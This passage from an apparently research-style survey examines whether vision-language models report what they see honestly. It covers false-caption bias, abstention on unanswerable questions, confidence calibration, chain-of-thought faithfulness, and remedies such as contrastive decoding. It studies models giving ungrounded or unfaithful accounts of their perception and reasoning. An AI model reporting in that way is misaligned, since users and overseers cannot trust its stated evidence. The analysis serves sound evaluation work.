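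Other experiments with false text suggest that it does not usually replace the model's representation of the image. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) paired photographs with captions for unrelated scenes and asked 11 open models what was in either the image or the caption. When results were averaged over captions placed before and after the image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B reported what was in the requested source almost perfectly. They could not have done this if captions placed first had overwritten the image representation. But a caption about a different scene may be easier to keep separate from the image than one that changes a single colour.

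*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined prompts that stated a false number or colour. In LLaVA-OneVision, disabling the attention heads responsible for copying the false statement reduced copying of the false colour by 94% and increased the reply's attention to the image tokens. This suggests that the false statement takes effect when the model produces its answer. If it had changed the image tokens to represent the false colour, more attention to them should not have reduced the copying so much.

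A direct test could place "the square is red" before a picture of a blue square and a yellow circle, and ask for the square's colour afterwards. The comparison run would begin with "the circle is red", which contains the same colour word but makes no claim about the square. Researchers could measure the strength of blue and red in both shapes, then copy the square's image tokens into a run without any statement. The possible effects would leave different patterns:

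| Effect of the false statement | Blue in the square | Red in the square | Answer after copying the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the image tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Blue", as before |
| Attention to colour | Stronger | Unchanged or weaker | "Blue", with more confidence |
| A trace of the word "red" | Unchanged | Stronger, whichever shape the statement names | Probably still "blue" |
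| A shift towards the claim | Weaker | Stronger only when the statement names the square | Moves towards "red" |

The last pattern would be strong evidence of perceptual bias, because the copied tokens would carry the false colour into a run without the claim. Repeating the test with blurred pictures would show whether the shift grows as the image becomes less clear. If it did, the model might be weighing the statement against the image. A shift just as large in a sharp picture would mean the words had distorted a colour the model could clearly detect.

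## What an honest report of seeing requires

When a model looks at a picture of a dog and writes "I see four legs", it makes a claim about the dog and also a claim about how it found out. A user who relies on that sentence needs it to meet three demands:

- **Truth:** The picture shows four legs.
- **Sincerity:** The sentence matches what the model internally represents about the picture.
- **Grounding:** The sentence depends on the picture in the way "I see" implies. Had the picture clearly shown five legs, the model would have written "five".

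A report can be true without being grounded. Suppose a model is asked how many legs a dog in an image has, and it recognises an ordinary dog and recalls the usual number. Its answer is true, and nothing in its representation contradicts it. But the answer isn't grounded, because the model would have written "four" however many legs the dog had.

### Which demands each failure breaks

| What happens | Truth | Sincerity | Grounding |
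|---|---|---|---|
| The model never captures the fifth leg and confidently answers "four" | Broken | Met, unless the model registers that the legs are unclear | Met if it counted the legs it captured, broken if it recalled the usual number |
| A sofa hides the hind legs, and the model says it sees four | Broken, even if the dog has four | Broken if the model registers that the hind legs are hidden | Broken |
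| The model registers five legs, but its prior overrules them | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| The model registers five legs but repeats a user's claim of four | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| No picture arrives, and the model describes one | Broken | Broken if the model registers that the picture is missing | Broken |

Perceptual bias can lead a model to sincerely report four legs when an image shows five. This happens when the model's prior or the user's claim has shifted its representation of the image towards four legs. The report is still false and badly grounded. Whether a model that yields to a user is insincere therefore depends on where in its processing the user's claim takes effect.

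### Whether "dishonest" is the right word

On one view, a speaker is dishonest when they assert something they don't believe, whether or not it is true. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models. It divides honesty into self-knowledge (recognising the limits of what one knows) and self-expression (faithfully conveying that knowledge). It treats hallucination separately, as a question of whether the output is accurate.

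On this view, a model that misses the fifth leg has made an honest mistake. A model that registers the leg and answers "four" may be dishonest, but only if the registered leg counts as a belief. A successful probe is not enough to show that it does, because in Zhang's matching experiments a probe could read an answer that had no effect on the model's choice. The case is stronger if the same information guides the model elsewhere, for example when it answers "five" to a reworded question. Even then, the model may have failed to retrieve the information when it answered "four", rather than tried to mislead.

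The other view is that someone who says they saw something is also saying how they know it. Suppose a witness hears a crash, infers that a driver ran a red light, and tells a court, "I saw him run it." Even if the driver did run the light and the witness is sure of it, the witness has misled the court, which will treat an inference as independent evidence.

A defender of the first view can reply that "I saw him" is itself an assertion, and that the witness knows it is false. The two views then differ only when speakers don't know where their information came from. A witness who mistakes an inference for a memory is honest on the first view, but has still given the court an unsupported guarantee.

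Models may often be in that position. Asadi and colleagues describe a mirage as a "false epistemic frame", meaning that the model wrongly treats the conversation as if it contained a picture. A mirage is dishonest only if the model has registered that the picture is missing, which Hong and Quan's results with blank images suggest sometimes happens. We can call every mirage "ungrounded" without needing a theory of what models believe.

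### Questions that the picture cannot answer

A direct test of sincerity is to ask a question that the picture can't settle and check whether the reply declines to answer or expresses uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues wrote 12,158 such questions, including why some elephants have gathered by the water. Across 28 models, an average of 21.3% of replies did one or the other. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision had the highest rate, 55.3%.

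These rates are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. About a third of the questions ask for opinions or philosophical judgments, which a model can discuss without claiming to have seen anything. And since refusal is the correct response to every question, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, avoided the last problem by using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs. They asked the models each question directly, then separately asked whether the picture contained enough information to answer it.

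| Models | Declined when asked directly: unanswerable | Declined when asked directly: answerable | Judged unanswerable: unanswerable | Judged unanswerable: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three commercial models | 16.3% | 2.0% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Asking the models whether a question was answerable made them much more cautious, and they wrongly rejected many answerable questions. It also made them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For the commercial models, the averages in the table imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.1 to 2.1.

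Information about whether a question was answerable was apparently present even when the models didn't use it. He and Chen found a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal vectors that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging answerability. When the model was simply answering, the same direction still ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 90% of the time, compared with 92% when it was judging answerability.

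Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, went further and tested whether such a signal affects what a model does. They made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome, while in the other a wall hides it, the clip ends too early or the question makes no sense. Their score penalises both careless answers and careless refusals:

score = accuracy × max(0, correct refusal rate − false refusal rate)

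Accuracy and false refusals are measured on the answerable videos, and correct refusals on the unanswerable ones. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at 0.292. Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised the best score to 0.568, which a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved. When six of the models answered an unanswerable question anyway, 87% to 99% of the answers examined relied on invented visual observations.

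Pramono and colleagues then took the average difference between Qwen3-VL-8B's vectors for unanswerable and answerable videos, and added it to the model's vectors while it watched answerable ones. Refusals rose from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the ordinary prompt. Adding the difference can therefore cause refusals, but the ordinary prompt almost completely blocks this effect in Qwen3-VL-8B. The block was weaker in a Gemma model and absent in a LLaVA model.

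Missing evidence may also be easier to report than conflicting evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that models declined to answer when the image or text was absent, but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A picture of a five-legged dog is conflicting evidence, since it contradicts what the model has learnt.

### Confidence in what is visible

A model could also be honest by saying how sure it is. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the picture or the reasoning, so Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give one score for each. The two scores combine into an overall confidence:

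overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

A low confidence score for what the model saw keeps its overall confidence low, even when the score for its reasoning is high. For example, scores of 0.2 for what it saw and 0.9 for its reasoning give an overall confidence of 0.33, well below their ordinary average of 0.55.

No dataset records how well a model has perceived each picture, so Xiao and colleagues estimated it. They rewarded the model for high visual confidence when masking 80% of the picture strongly changed its word probabilities and when those probabilities were concentrated on a few words. Across 13 benchmarks, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The best competing method reached 0.167.

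Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested what these scores depend on, using mathematical questions with pictures. They replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one and changed nothing else. The confidence scores barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82% to 90% of cases for the version that Xiao and colleagues had trained. Phrases such as "let me recheck" didn't reliably lower confidence either.

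A model can be well calibrated without checking its answers, by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 70% of days. The trained model's scores are more informative than that because they help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but they may mostly reflect how hard the question is.

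However, the picture was still available when Yang and colleagues replaced the description. If a model's confidence were based on the image tokens, swapping the description should not change the score. The result shows that the score is a poor guide to the quality of the description, but not that it is independent of the picture. Swapping the picture while keeping the description would test whether the score depends on the picture.

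### Whether written reasoning names what drove the answer

Models often explain an answer by pointing to details in the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checked whether those details had mattered. The researchers built more than 5,000 test cases, each with a question, a picture and a copy of the picture that lacked one object. They measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved between the two pictures:

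shift = ½ × Σ |probability with the object − probability without it|

Suppose removing an object changes the probabilities of three answers from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes, ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0), or 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

Across eight open models, the average correlation between the shift and a mention of the object was weak.

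| When the model wrote its explanation | Questions needing general knowledge | Judging a statement about a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 0.200 | 0.129 |
| After answering | 0.303 | 0.264 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The editing process itself does not explain most of the result. One model's probabilities shifted by an average of 0.096 when the image editor removed an object, and by 0.035 when it redrew pictures without removing anything.

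Explanations written after the answer did better, which is surprising because they can be rationalisations. One possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning often begins by listing what is in the scene, so it mentions objects whether or not they matter. The test also counts any mention of an object, even if the model never claims that the object influenced its answer.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied models whose reasoning includes pieces of the image as well as text. Altering the visual steps hardly changed the answers, while altering the written steps changed them considerably. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found only a weak link between describing the picture faithfully and reaching the right answer, so a user can't confirm one by checking the other.

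### What the remedies reveal about the bias

A remedy that works gives some evidence about what was wrong. Ma and colleagues compared eight remedies on ViSiP-Bench, their benchmark of rare but real scenes, using Qwen3-VL-8B. Adherence is how often the model, once shown the picture, keeps a wrong answer it gave without it.

| Remedy | Adherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.6% | 53.0% |
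| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.7% | 43.1% |
| More attention to image tokens | 42.1% | 52.1% |
| Contrastive decoding | 39.2% | 55.5% |
| More attention and contrast with a text-only run | 39.0% | 55.2% |
| Training that penalises answers given without an image | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Training to prefer visually grounded answers | 37.1% | 57.3% |
| Training on unusual facts (MAPS) | 35.1% | 59.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. About five of those points came from answers based on prior expectation and three from other mistakes. Once a model writes down the expected answer, that answer becomes part of its input, which could explain the expectation-based errors but not the others. But in the TRAPSBench videos, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash decline unanswerable questions more often. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt more often than the other reasoning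 models tested, but usually answered anyway.

Increasing attention to the image tokens had almost no effect, much as on CounterCount, so too little attention to the image is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors either.

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the picture and once with a distorted copy. It then lowers the score of any answer that does well without clear visual evidence:

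new score = (1 + α) × score with the picture − α × score with the distorted copy

Suppose α is 1 and the model is given a picture of a five-legged dog. With the clear picture, "four" scores 5.0 and "five" scores 4.5. With the distorted copy, "four" still scores 5.0 but "five" drops to 2.0. The new scores are 2 × 5.0 − 5.0 = 5.0 for "four" and 2 × 4.5 − 2.0 = 7.0 for "five", so the model now gives the correct answer, "five".

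If the model had never captured the fifth leg, "five" would have scored 2.0 both times and "four" would have stayed ahead. When the method corrects an answer, the picture must already have pushed the model somewhat toward the right one, which rules out a complete perceptual failure but not perceptual bias. The method lowered adherence by only 3.5 points, so most of the errors had another cause or came from a prior too strong for this method to correct.

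MAPS, Ma and colleagues' method, first finds questions on which a model gives one of ten options a probability above 90% without seeing a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes 20 true sentences about exceptions to each of these expectations, and the model is trained on them. The training includes no new pictures, yet the model's accuracy on pictures rises by 7.7 points. Where its answers improved, the model had probably captured the relevant detail already, and its prior had been too strong. This doesn't prove that the bias was purely in the model's judgment, because the training might also have changed how later layers process the image tokens.

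Every picture in the benchmark shows something unusual, so a model could improve just by choosing unusual answers more often. Two results count against this explanation for MAPS. Without pictures, the model chose the unusual answer to 147 of the 4,500 questions before training and 154 after. Its accuracy on a separate set of ordinary photographs stayed about the same.

### The cost of weakening priors

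The method with the lowest adherence made the model much worse in other ways. The table shows how the three kinds of training affected what the model expected without a picture and its accuracy on difficult academic questions (MMMU-Pro) and everyday photographs (RealWorldQA).

| Training | Unusual answers without a picture | Academic questions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 55.9% | 71.5% |
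| Penalising answers given without an image | 385 | 41.9% | 53.1% |
| Preferring visually grounded answers | 209 | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| MAPS | 154 | 56.8% | 71.7% |

The penalty lowered the model's confidence in things that are usually true, and its score on everyday photographs fell by 18 points. MAPS avoided this by changing only the model's very strong expectations. When Ma and colleagues lowered the threshold from 90% to 50%, adherence fell by another two points, but accuracy on the academic questions dropped to 50.9%.

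Contrastive decoding has a different drawback, because it counts the visual evidence more than once. In the earlier example, the blurred photograph favoured five legs by 100 to one, but the correct odds were still 1,000 to one for four. If the distorted copy leaves the model with only its prior, contrastive decoding raises the strength of the visual evidence to the power of 1 + α. With α at 1, the odds for four fall to ten to one. With α at 2, they become ten to one for five, and the model reports five legs.

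Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models photographs with documents that could be true or false, and compared how heavily each model weighted the two sources. Relative to the information they got from each source alone, two LLaVA models gave the text 1.2 to 1.3 times the weight of the image, while InternVL3 gave it only 0.7 times the weight. Falling back on the image when the document seemed unreliable did not help if the image was heavily degraded. A rule that always favours the image would therefore prevent some errors caused by false text but cause others when the image is poor.

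### A report that keeps its sources apart

A model doesn't need to suppress its priors if it labels them. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog half hidden by a sofa, mentions that the dog lost a hind leg in an accident, and asks how many legs it has. The report could have three parts and a conclusion:

| Part | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Visible | A dog's head and two front legs. The sofa hides the rest. |
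| Inferred | Dogs usually have four legs. |
| Supplied by the user | This dog lost a hind leg. The picture neither confirms nor contradicts this. |
| Conclusion | Probably three legs, based mainly on what you told me. |

For the five-legged dog, the model would report "five legs" in the first part and could add in the second that someone has probably edited the picture. It would then use its prior to interpret the observation without replacing it. A doctor who reads such a report on a scan can also avoid counting the patient's symptoms twice.

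Researchers could test each part of the report by changing one source at a time. The part describing what is visible should change if they edit out a front leg, but not if they change the user's story. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) uses a similar design for videos, altering either the question or the video to see which one the response follows.

Hua and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can separate sources. Given a picture and an unrelated caption, the strongest models they tested could report the content of either almost perfectly. This ability depends partly on labels in the input. When the researchers removed the markers around the image and the caption, three of the best models still reported the picture reliably but reported the caption at about chance. Vectors trained to disrupt the markers could make the models consistently report the wrong source. Clearly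 labeling what the user supplies should therefore make the third part of the report more reliable.

Labels in the output are weaker protection. Xiao and colleagues' separate visual confidence score hardly changed when Yang and colleagues altered the visual description it was supposed to rate. Acknowledging an influence also doesn't remove it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found that adding a misleading text cue could make models both acknowledge the cues more often and make more of the errors the cues suggested.

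The hardest distinction to draw is probably between what is visible and what the model has inferred. A picture and a caption occupy separate places in the input, but knowledge from training isn't in the input, so no marker can identify it. Software around the model could check a statement listed as "visible" by covering the relevant area of the picture and asking again. If the model still reports four legs when the legs are covered, that statement belongs under "inferred".
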